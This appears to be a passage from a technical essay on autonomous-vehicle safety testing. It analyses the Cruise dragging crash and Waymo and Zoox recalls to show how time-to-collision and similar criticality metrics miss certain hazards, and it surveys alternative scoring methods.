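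The public version of the analysis describes a collision-detection system with a threshold for detecting an impact and responses that depend on the type of object, the location of the impact and the estimated severity, but it doesn't identify the system as a trained model. The mislabelled lane edge was a map error. Losing track of the pedestrian may well have involved learned perception, but Cruise redacted most of the description of that part of the software.

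The dragging resulted from an error about the pedestrian's position, not from misclassifying her. After a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so a correct label would not have changed its response. The crash is weaker evidence about learned systems than it first appears, because a conventional tracker that lost her behind the bumper could have led to the same pull-over.

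### Scores after first contact

When the robotaxi came to its first stop, the gap to the pedestrian and the closing speed were both zero, so the TTC formula divides zero by zero. Programs that return infinity whenever the closing speed isn't above zero would rate the scene as perfectly safe. Two-dimensional versions that check for overlapping outlines would return zero, the most dangerous value.

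Neither result helps to judge what the car does next. The table compares the robotaxi's behaviour with the correct response, which was to stay where it was. The table assumes that the pedestrian moved at the car's speed during the dragging.

| Measure | Car stays still | Car drags her 20 feet |
|---|---|---|
| TTC from gap and closing speed | Undefined, or infinite by convention | Undefined, or infinite by convention |
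| TTC from overlapping outlines | 0 s | 0 s |
| Required deceleration | Undefined, or 0 by convention | Undefined, or 0 by convention |
| Severity from closing speed | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest TTC in the whole scenario | 0 s | 0 s |

Severity measures based on delta-v also fail here, because they estimate the harm from a collision between bodies moving at different speeds, while dragging injures someone who is moving with the car. Measuring this phase would require other inputs, such as whether anyone is touching the car and how far it moves before that person is free.

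The lowest TTC in the scenario reaches zero at first contact and cannot fall further, so nothing the car does in the next nine seconds can make the score worse. If a tester ranked crashes by this value, a brief bump and a long dragging would tie for most critical.

### Could the robotaxi have avoided the first impact?

Cruise wrote on its website that the robotaxi "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman argues that the car could have stopped in time.

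Whether the car could have avoided contact depends on which event should have made it brake. Exponent calculated that, allowing for the delay in the brakes, the last chance to avoid contact came 0.78 s beforehand. The pedestrian landed in the lane at that same moment. Koopman is therefore right that an immediate response would have prevented the impact, but only if the software needed no time to recognise her. It took 0.37 s to predict a collision and another 0.16 s to command braking.

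Braking earlier could still have made the impact less severe, though Exponent did not calculate by how much. If the robotaxi had braked at 8 m/s² as soon as it predicted the collision, with no delay in the brakes, it would have hit her at about 9 mph instead of 18.6 mph. A real braking system would have slowed it less.

The case for avoidability is much stronger if the robotaxi should have responded when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. It then had 2.1 s before its last chance to brake, and its recorded speeds put it about 23 m from where it later hit her. Braking at 1.3 m/s² from then on would have been enough, the same light braking the Waymo needed 5 m from the pole. These figures are hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that even a response to the Nissan's impact might not have helped. The reason may be in a redacted passage.

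Exponent assumed that human drivers take 2 to 3 s to react to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who saw the Nissan hit the pedestrian and reacted in 2 s would have started braking 0.9 s before contact, just early enough to avoid hitting her. One who took 2.5 s would have been too late, and some drivers would not have noticed the first collision because of glare or the pillar beside the windscreen. Exponent's view that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her is plausible, although by its own figures the margin is small.

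Koopman objects that Exponent switches between standards, sometimes comparing the robotaxi with an ordinary driver and sometimes with a machine. He points out that companies promote automated vehicles partly for their sensors and fast reactions, and by that standard 2.1 s was ample time.

Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for accelerating while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane. Its speed rose by 8 mph in those 2.6 s because the prediction model predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Koopman calls the acceleration a potential violation, and the law's wording is open to interpretation.

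Slowing for every pedestrian standing in the next lane could cause rear-end collisions, because drivers behind may not expect the braking. Slowing after a car in the next lane has just hit somebody is much easier to justify because such crashes are rare.

### Was such a case foreseeable?

Cruise's staff thought that nobody could reasonably have expected this crash. Koopman quotes "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" from their discussions of whether the car should have kept track of the pedestrian. The sequence was unusual. The pedestrian stopped in traffic, and the Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the one lane where a robotaxi was approaching.

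Koopman answers that developers should not exclude a scenario just because they find it hard to believe. The pedestrian could also have got in front of the robotaxi more simply, by noticing the Nissan and running back towards the kerb. A car that slowed down in response to the developing conflict would have been better prepared for both outcomes.

The post-contact failure needed far fewer coincidences than the crash did. Cruise stated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) for recall 23E-086 that its software might wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Someone could be there after tripping, falling off a bicycle or collapsing. The recall covered 950 systems and software that Cruise had used since October 2021.

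Cruise estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Over 127 million miles, the distance cited earlier for Waymo's fleet, a fault with that frequency would cause between one and 13 such collisions. The filing doesn't show how Cruise reached the estimate. Even the lower rate would matter for a large fleet, but a developer with a small fleet could drive for years without seeing a case.

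Cruise made the estimate in about three weeks by reviewing old driving data and running simulations of similar circumstances. The company could therefore study the fault in simulation without another real injury, and it had the means to do so before the crash. This doesn't prove that Cruise would have found the fault, because it is much easier to choose the right simulations once a crash has shown what to look for.

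Road data alone gave Cruise few chances to learn how its cars behaved after hitting a person. According to NHTSA, the company identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which only five involved a collision and three caused injuries. A safety programme built on conflicts would have had more than 200 cases without contact for each collision.

NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians. It closed the case in January 2025, noting that the recall dealt with behaviour after a collision and that Cruise had ceased operations. In its closing summary, NHTSA wrote that the cars took avoiding action in all five collisions, but it made no finding on whether they should have acted sooner. Cruise's software update would have kept the robotaxi stationary after its first stop, but the company did not claim that it would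 have prevented the first impact.

### A fallen scooter rider beside a Zoox robotaxi

A similar fault appeared in a less serious crash at another company. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground next to it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the collision.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes the fault in more general terms. A vehicle that was stationary, about to set off or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could lose track of a person lying in certain positions right beside it, and might then drive away without detecting them. Zoox paused its driverless operations, updated the software and recalled 270 vehicles within two weeks.

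A filter might have kept this recording because the scooter's TTC to the robotaxi fell to zero. But the rider's approach would have triggered the alarm, and the alarm would have ended before the robotaxi made its mistake. If the rider had fallen beside the car without hitting it, there might have been no alarm. The robotaxi was stationary, so its required deceleration was zero, and a person lying next to a car is not on a collision course with it as long as the car drives straight ahead.

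Zoox wrote that the fault posed no such risk at higher speeds. It said its vehicles were highly unlikely to lose track of a person while moving, and that a separate system would detect an impact and alert remote staff. That separate system is similar to what Koopman recommends, provided the car stays still until the staff have looked. Zoox did not state whether the tracking failure came from a trained model. Under the cause, it wrote only that the vehicle might not detect a person in those positions at low speed.

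### A cat under a Waymo

On 27 October 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco drove over a well-known neighbourhood cat called KitKat, which later died. Surveillance footage reported by Mission Local (2025) showed that the cat had been under the stationary car for about 25 s while the car waited for passengers. A woman crouched by the front tyre and tried to coax the cat out, and the car left within seconds of her backing away. Waymo had first stated that the cat darted under the car as it was pulling away.

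The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) reports that Waymo confirmed its cars have no sensors underneath. Once the cat was out of view, the software could account for it only by keeping a record of where it had gone or by inferring its presence from the woman's behaviour. The software did respond to the woman as an obstacle, since the car waited until she was out of its path, but her peering under the car apparently did not trigger a check for what was there.

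Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that automated vehicles lack object permanence, the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight. In both cases, the software did not keep acting as though someone might be there after it lost sight of them. Her further claim that automated vehicles "don't have a memory" is too broad, because the Cruise robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute.

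A human driver can't see under a car either and might also have driven off, but could have noticed the cat going under the bumper or asked the woman what was wrong. She told The New York Times that she had considered hitting one of the car's cameras or screaming.

The cat's case also shows a problem with measuring positions from above. In that view, the cat's outline overlapped the car's for the whole 25 s, so a two-dimensional TTC would have been zero while the cat sat unharmed under the stationary car. It would have stayed at zero when the car began to move, even though the danger had changed. If the object list left the cat out, there would have been no score for it.

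On 6 December 2025, a robotaxi run by the company Hello hit two people near a pedestrian crossing in Zhuzhou, China, according to the AI Incident Database. One was trapped under the car until bystanders and police lifted it. Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) describes a video of the rescue. Authorities suspended the service, and police commissioned tests of the vehicle. This crash may belong with the others, but only if the car drove on after first contact. If it stopped and stayed still, its behaviour after contact was correct, however serious the collision.

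### Tests that end at first contact

Some simulated tests, including those in the study of dangerously moving pedestrians described earlier, end the run as soon as the test car hits something. This makes sense for counting collisions. In a simulation of the Cruise crash, however, the run would end when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, 1.83 s before the dragging began. The tester would record a collision that Cruise considered unavoidable and might blame the Nissan.

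Screening with a reference driver could make this worse. If a simulated competent driver also hit the pedestrian, the tester might discard the scenario as too hard to be informative. That would be reasonable when testing whether the car avoids the first impact, but an unavoidable crash is still a good test of whether the car stays still afterwards.

Better driving can also keep a test from revealing the fault. Suppose a new software version brakes when the Nissan hits the pedestrian and stops several metres short of her. It passes the replayed scenario, but the replay doesn't test whether the collision-detection system can identify which side of the car she is on. The old error could remain until another person fell too close for the car to stop.

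Such a test might not include the Zoox and Waymo cases. The scooter rider hit a stationary robotaxi, so a tester could record the collision as somebody else's and end the test. The cat was under the car before the car touched it. To find these failures, a test has to continue after contact or start with the car at rest and a person or animal beside or beneath it, and then check whether the car moves.

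## Flooded roads, closed lanes and school buses: hazards with no collision course

A criticality metric can measure the distance to a pole, chain or pedestrian if the software has noticed it, but several recent recalls concern dangers that come from a place or a traffic rule. One Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater, others drove along motorway lanes that road crews had closed, and others passed stopped school buses. Most of the time in these cases, nothing was on a collision course with the car, so the correct TTC was infinite or undefined and the correct required deceleration was zero.

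### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away and that no one was injured. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles but did not state a cause.

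The software had detected the water, so this was a planning failure. The filing doesn't show whether the decision to continue came from a trained model or a hand-written rule.

The usual formulas don't apply to floodwater because it isn't a road user. A tester could treat the edge of the flood as a wall. At 40 mph and 50 m from the edge, TTC would be 2.8 s and the required deceleration 3.2 m/s², and both would get worse as the car approached. But this method would also flag every puddle, because neither formula includes the depth and current that the danger depends on.

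Slowing down also improves the score more than it reduces the danger. At 10 m from the water's edge, going from 20 to 10 mph cuts the required deceleration from 4.0 to 1.0 m/s². That drop fairly reflects the danger if the car is going to stop, but a car that drives into deep, fast water at 10 mph can still lose control.

### Closed motorway lanes

Waymo has filed two recalls over closed motorway lanes. It submitted the first, 26E-035, to NHTSA on 17 June 2026 and amended it on 2 July. The amended report covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 entries into construction zones: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Waymo also refers to "other events" without saying how many.

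In April, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. In May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, they drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or had failed to recognise the zone, so it is unclear whether planning or perception was at fault.

The second recall, 26E-086, prompted the press reports of November 2026. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo filed it on 19 November and reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

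The three incidents of 9 November are separate from an earlier event involving three Waymo robotaxis. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that these robotaxis entered a construction zone on 5 November. On 6 November another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited these two events when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November.

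Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 55 mph along an empty closed lane, with a works lorry parked further ahead. The filings don't include speeds, so 55 mph is an assumption.

| Distance to the lorry | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 8.1 s | 1.5 m/s² |
| 100 m | 4.1 s | 3.0 m/s² |
| 50 m | 2.0 s | 6.0 m/s² |
| 37 m | 1.5 s | 8.2 m/s² |

A filter with a TTC threshold of 1.5 s would flag the drive only at 37 m, where stopping in time takes slightly more than the 8 m/s² of braking assumed possible on a dry road. Required deceleration would flag it earlier, since it exceeds 3.5 m/s² at 86 m. But if the car leaves the lane before that point, neither measure flags the drive.

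Workers on foot are a harder case. TTC is infinite while a worker stands beside the lane, outside the car's path. If the worker steps out 25 m ahead of a car at 55 mph, the car needs to brake at about 12 m/s², so the score jumps directly from perfectly safe to hopeless.

Some metrics would even score the closed lane favourably. The acceleration-based measure of Wang and colleagues scores a situation by its easiest way out, which can be a move into a free lane. A lane closed by a road crew, and therefore empty, would count as one. A planner built on similar reasoning could choose that lane over one full of slow traffic, which would fit Waymo's phrase about "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Waymo hasn't published enough about its planner to confirm this.

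The low-severity objection doesn't apply here, though it has some force for car-park chains. By Joksch's formula, a change in speed of 55 mph carries a 36 per cent risk of death, over 2,000 times the risk at 8 mph. The cars also carried passengers on at least some of these trips. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger said that his Waymo sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance, and that he thought he and his fiancée would die.

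The absence of collisions in the 11 autumn incidents is only mildly reassuring. If the incidents were independent, that result would still be compatible with a collision risk of almost one in four per incident.

### School buses and police hand signals

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo's description also mentions features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. These features may have interfered with the rule for school buses, but this is a guess.

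The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, a Waymo drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

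A car passing a stopped school bus in the next lane has an infinite TTC to the bus. If a student clears the car's lane 3 s before the car gets there, post-encroachment time (PET) is 3 s, which looks unremarkable. But the rule against passing is mainly meant to protect children the driver can't see yet. If a child steps out 4 m ahead of a car at 15 mph, TTC drops from infinity to 0.6 s, and the car must brake at 5.6 m/s² to stop in time, even if it reacts instantly.

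The roadside observers who used the old General Motors technique would have recorded every one of these violations, with or without a child.

A related Waymo recall, 26E-087, did begin with a collision. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the robotaxi to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Until that vehicle appeared, there was no other road user for which to calculate a TTC. The officer's signal was the only warning, and the software stopped acting on it once the officer was out of sight, much as the Waymo in San Francisco did with the cat.

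### Wide turns and heavy smoke at Zoox

Zoox's recall 25E-090 concerns robotaxis that crossed into the opposing lane on wide turns. The score for such a turn depends on oncoming traffic. With none, TTC is infinite. With a car 60 m away at 30 mph and the robotaxi heading towards it at 10 mph, TTC is 3.4 s. If the robotaxi then stops in the wrong lane, the other driver needs to brake at only 1.5 m/s². If the car were 20 m away instead, its driver would need to brake at 4.5 m/s², and a filter set at 3.5 m/s² would keep the clip.

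The software makes the same mistake in all three situations. A developer with a large fleet who used criticality metrics would probably still discover it from the busy junctions, but only after someone has had to brake hard. A check for crossing the centre line would find it sooner.

In July 2026 Zoox filed a recall, 26E-044, over robotaxis that could drive into heavy smoke. Smoke is dangerous partly because the car can't stop within the distance it can see. At 30 mph, a car that takes half a second to start braking and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 18 m to stop. If its sensors reach only 10 m into the smoke, it would have to slow to about 21 mph to stop in time for a stationary object. TTC doesn't account for sensing range, so it stays infinite at both speeds until an object comes into view.

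Smoke can also produce the opposite score, a false alarm, if it registers as a solid object, as the steam did in the earlier example. But that error would make the car stop outside the smoke, which may be right if there is a fire behind it.

### A wrong metric or the wrong use of one

| Hazard | TTC before anyone is in the way | What the danger depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Undefined | Depth and current |
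| Closed motorway lane | Infinite | Workers and equipment further on |
| Stopped school bus | Infinite | Children the car can't see |
| Opposing lane | Infinite | Whether oncoming traffic arrives |
| Heavy smoke | Infinite, or an alarm if the smoke counts as solid | How far the sensors can see |

TTC did not apply to the flood because there was no second road user to collide with, and it was not designed to estimate water depth.

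This defence justifies the formula but not every use of it. A car driving towards deep water is at risk if it continues, so the situation is critical by Westhofen and colleagues' definition, even though there is no collision course for TTC to measure. If a program then files the clip under "safe", that label goes beyond what the formula measures.

The defence is stronger for flooded roads than for closed lanes or school buses. Losing control in a flood isn't a collision with a road user, so TTC doesn't measure it. In a closed lane or beside a school bus, the likely harm is an ordinary collision with a person, which criticality metrics are supposed to predict. They miss it because they cover only people already in view and on a converging path.

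### Rules, maps and operating limits

Developers can answer that they don't need a criticality metric for these hazards. Traffic law already forbids passing a school bus with its lights flashing, and a map can mark a closed ramp. Each ADS also has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its developer allows it to drive, which can exclude flooded areas or all motorways. Handling these hazards separately is sensible, and when a rule defines the hazard, checking the rule is far simpler than predicting a collision.

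But the filings show all three safeguards failing in practice.

The school-bus rule was known in advance, and the cars partly obeyed it. Waymo finished installing its software fix in November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the fix, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That may reflect a real improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees it.

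Human help can also fail. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, describes a January 2026 case in which a Waymo stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because a remote agent had wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If that account is right, the remote agent made the mistake, and it was not a learned failure.

Maps are most useful for announced closures. After the Phoenix entries in April, Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. A map of planned works can't include every cone a crew puts out or moves overnight, so the car still has to recognise the cones and give them priority over other hazards. Waymo's June software was meant to improve both, and the company resumed motorway driving on 25 June.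 The incidents in the second recall began just over three months later.

The operating limits for floods had gaps too. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets. Those may have been slower streets, which the April limits didn't cover. Even so, the people setting the limits had to predict where the water would be, and wherever they were wrong, the car had to respond correctly on its own.

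A broad enough limit does keep robotaxis out of closed motorway lanes, and Waymo has imposed one for now by suspending driverless motorway service across the country. To get California's ban lifted, CBS News reports, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A long record of motorway driving with a high TTC wouldn't be enough, because a robotaxi alone in a closed lane also has a high TTC.

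## Other ways to score or sample scenarios so that these failures are tested

Because a high TTC can't rule these dangers out, testers need other ways to choose scenarios. Researchers have built scores from the planner's behaviour, the uncertainty of learned models, traffic rules and lists of difficult circumstances. Nobody seems to have tried these scores on the crashes and recalls of Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Zoox, so any judgement about which of those cases a score would have selected is inferred from how the score works.

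### How much a perception error changes the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed grading an object detector by its effect on a planner. They run one planner twice on a recorded scene, once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's objects. Each run gives a probability for every 0.3 m square that the car might occupy over the next four seconds. The score compares the two sets of probabilities:

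PKL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of a square given the true objects, q is its probability given the detected ones, and the sum runs over all squares and time steps. A score of zero means the detector's errors did not change the plan.

Suppose a planner can only stop or drive on. It gives stopping a probability of 90 per cent when the detector finds a pole in its path, but only 5 per cent when the detector misses the pole. The score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.95) = 2.4. Missing a pole beside the road might change the probability of stopping only from 6 to 5 per cent, for a score of 0.001. Closing speed doesn't appear in the formula, so a missed pole can score as high at 8 mph as at 30 mph.

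Philion and colleagues also asked people which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes in which their score disagreed with a standard detection score. Their score matched 79 per cent of the 730 answers. Some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task, for example by assuming that the car had crashed.

The planner was a neural network trained on about 1.2 million recorded trajectories from the nuScenes dataset. The position it predicted as most likely was on average 1.27 m from the true one, a large error when a car misses a pole by half a metre. The labels are a bigger problem because they cover ten classes, including cars, pedestrians and road barriers, but not utility poles or chains. If both the labels and the detector leave out a chain, the two runs are identical and the score is zero.

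With better labels, this method would probably have selected Waymo's collisions with gates and chains if the software had failed to detect them. Whether it would have selected the Phoenix pole collision depends on the planner. Waymo's own software gave the pole a low damage score, so a planner that ignores such objects would make the same plan with or without it. A separate planner that treats every labelled object as solid would make a very different plan when the pole was included. With either planner, the method would not have selected the flooded road in San Antonio, where the software detected the water and drove on anyway.

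A large change of plan also isn't always dangerous. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) contrasts an error that causes a long detour with one that barely changes the path but makes the car hit something. It therefore looks at how the planner rates its options, and separates errors that change how the options compare from errors that don't. This method can also detect an error that brought the planner close to a different choice without changing the final path.

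Some researchers avoid running a planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only visible objects that affect motion planning, and measures errors at their corners instead of their centres. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses geometric constraints on the boxes around objects, and checks the resulting score against collision rates in simulation. Like the effort-based metrics described earlier, these methods take less computation to apply to a large dataset. But a score that leaves out hidden objects would miss the police officer whom passing traffic hid from a Waymo.

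### Inserting hypothetical objects, poles and chains

A tester can also find out where an object would matter before anyone knows whether one is there. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, add a hypothetical object to the planner's input at one position after another and record whether the chosen action changes. The positions that change it form a "decision-sensitivity field":

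field = all positions x where plan(scene + object at x) ≠ plan(scene)

Their main planner keeps its speed unless an object requires braking. It slows down if the required deceleration is at least 1.0 m/s² and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s². For a car keeping its speed at 8 mph (3.58 m/s), the field therefore covers the path from the bumper to 6.4 m ahead, since 3.58² / (2 × 1.0) = 6.4. The metric is still required deceleration, but the program applies it to places where the perception software has reported nothing.

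Pham Cong and colleagues designed the method to save computing time. It first processes a small copy of the camera image, then processes the sensitive places in more detail. Of the labelled objects that required braking and were missed in the small copy, the method found 41 per cent on nuScenes, 51 per cent on Argoverse 2 and 75 per cent on Argoverse-HD. Placing the same detailed views at random found only 8 to 18 per cent.

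The detailed detector also missed most of the remaining undetected objects when it examined the whole image. Directing a detector to the right part of an image doesn't help if it can't recognise the object there. This was an existing detector pretrained on COCO, an image collection whose 80 object classes include neither utility poles nor chains.

In 465 simulated drives, cars using the method missed 0.28 necessary braking episodes per drive, compared with 0.33 when the detector examined every whole image in detail. Preventable collisions occurred in 0.4 per cent of drives with the method and 1.1 per cent with whole-image detection, or about two collisions against five, which is too few to show a difference.

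Developers could use the field to choose where to put difficult objects in tests. They would take an ordinary recorded approach, find the places where a solid box would make the car brake, and replace the box with a chain, a half-open gate, a wooden pole or an overhanging trailer hitch. If the car brakes for the box but not for the chain, the fault lies in how the software perceives or classifies the chain. If it brakes for neither, the planner is more likely to be at fault.

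The test needs realistic sensor data. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them at 10 m is 3.5 cm, so a thin horizontal chain can hang between two beams. A simulator that adds the chain directly to the object list removes this difficulty from the test. Testing 12 objects at four speeds in five kinds of lighting takes 240 runs, which is quick in simulation but slow on a track.

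Such tests would plausibly have exposed the faults behind the Phoenix pole collision and the collisions with gates and chains, if the testers had included those objects. The testers would also have had to leave the space around the pole empty, because Waymo's software would have steered around a neighbouring obstacle. No published experiment seems to report how often an ADS overlooks chains or gates inserted in this way.

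### Uncertainty and disagreement among models

If several models give different answers for the same scene, at least one of them is wrong. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) applies this to stop signs by training several detectors separately and using the standard deviation of their probabilities as a measure of uncertainty. If five detectors output probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for a sign, the standard deviation is 0.35. If all five output 0.02, the standard deviation is zero, even though they have all missed the sign.

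Training several models takes several times the compute, and the models may still make the same errors. The stop-sign detectors were all trained on the same dataset, so none of them saw the cases it lacked. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute. It runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

These scores find difficult traffic. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested both methods on more than 250 simulated failures. The methods predicted most failures several seconds ahead and detected 6 to 15 per cent more failures than two earlier warning methods did.

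Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, used dropout to measure a learned driver's uncertainty about what to do and about how good its situation was. Among the most uncertain tenth of simulated vehicles, 14.96 per cent collided, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 1.01 per cent of the least uncertain tenth. The simulation gave each driver the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so the result concerns planning and can't show whether uncertainty would reveal that a car had overlooked a pole.

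*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) measures a planner's uncertainty from the ratings the planner gives to 100 candidate paths. It sorts the paths into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the ratings in each. It then calculates the entropy of the five totals, which is zero if one direction gets the whole score and 1.61 if all five get equal shares. A value above 0.8 counts as a warning.

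The table compares this measure with three others on recorded driving. A failure is a frame in which the planner's driving score is zero. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy and a failure share of 15.6 per cent.

| Source of uncertainty | Failures caught | Frames flagged | Share of flagged frames that were failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between safety, comfort and progress ratings | 41.3% | 29% | 22% |
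| Entropy over 100 separate paths | 61.7% | 33% | 29% |
| Entropy over groups of similarly rated paths | 62.5% | 32% | 31% |
| Entropy over five directions | 62.8% | 30% | 32% |

The best measure catches about twice as many failures as flagging the same number of frames at random, but it misses more than a third of the failures. The figures are also inconsistent. Sima and colleagues report an average driving score of 90.3 out of 100 for this planner, but if 15.6 per cent of frames had scored zero, the average couldn't exceed 84.4.

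The entropy calculation can also miss failures. A planner split evenly between driving straight on and steering slightly left has an entropy of 0.69, which is below the threshold. Because the calculation groups paths mainly by direction, entropy may barely rise when a planner is split between braking and not braking for a chain straight ahead. In one example from Sima and colleagues' paper, the planner confidently chose a path that left the drivable area, and their correction for uncertain plans didn't change the choice.

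Zoox's crash in Las Vegas is an example of the same weakness. The company blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction", so an uncertainty score taken from that predictor would probably have been low. Required deceleration would have flagged the crash. An uncertainty score would more likely have flagged the towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit, because separately trained predictors are more likely to disagree about an unusual vehicle.

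Choosing scenarios by high uncertainty can also select the busy scenes that criticality metrics already favour. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 most uncertain moments in a set of simulated drives. Of these, 83 involved other road users, and the other 17 had no visible cause. Collisions occurred in seven, and another nine contained unsafe behaviour such as cutting across traffic. The 17 moments with no visible cause may be the most useful to a tester looking for learned failures, since the traffic doesn't explain them.

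### Surprise scores

Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, measure how strongly other road users would react if one vehicle drove differently. They take five seconds of recorded movement, replace one vehicle's past path with another plausible path, and let a learned model predict everyone else's next four seconds:

surprise potential = distance between the predictions before and after the change

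The score is higher the more the vehicle's behaviour affects others, for example if a different approach would make a cyclist stop or another car swerve.

To check the score, five people each chose the more interactive scenario in 1,000 pairs. A model trained on their answers then ranked the rest of the data. The best surprise scores had a rank correlation of more than 0.82 with this ranking, compared with less than 0.3 for simple measures, including TTC.

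This is strong evidence that the score detects interaction, but the question wasn't which scenario was more dangerous. The ranking model was also built like a motion predictor, so it may behave in some ways like the predictors used to compute the score. Ding and colleagues attribute most false alarms to unstable predictions, which change greatly when the input changes slightly.

The score would plausibly select the Cruise pedestrian crash, because the robotaxi, the Nissan and the pedestrian could all affect one another. It would reject the pole and chain collisions, because poles and chains don't react to traffic. A robotaxi alone in a closed motorway lane would also score low.

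Surprise can instead mean the difference between what a model predicted and what then happened. Cruise's collision with the articulated bus would score highly on that measure, because the software expected the rear section to keep moving when it was slowing down. The measure is easy to calculate because every recording eventually shows what the other vehicles did, but it works only for vehicles the software has detected and tracked.

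### Scores for broken traffic rules

A rule score can be bad even when there is nobody nearby. The main score in NAVSIM, the test that Sima and colleagues used, shows how this works:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. The part in brackets combines time-to-collision, comfort and progress. A car that leaves the road smoothly on an empty street may get full marks for everything in the brackets, but its DAC is zero, so its total score is zero.

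Such failures are common enough in learned planners that researchers target them directly. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) added safety constraints to the training and use of DiffusionDrive, which reduced its zero-score failures by 48 per cent and its departures from the drivable area by more than 65 per cent.

A rule can also give a distance that guides a search for violations. For a school bus with its stop arm out, the score could be the smallest distance between the car's front and the point where it must stop, counted as negative once the car passes that point. A car that stops 5 m short and then creeps forward 2 m scores 3 m. A search program could look for scenarios that lower this score, even with no child or other car in the scene.

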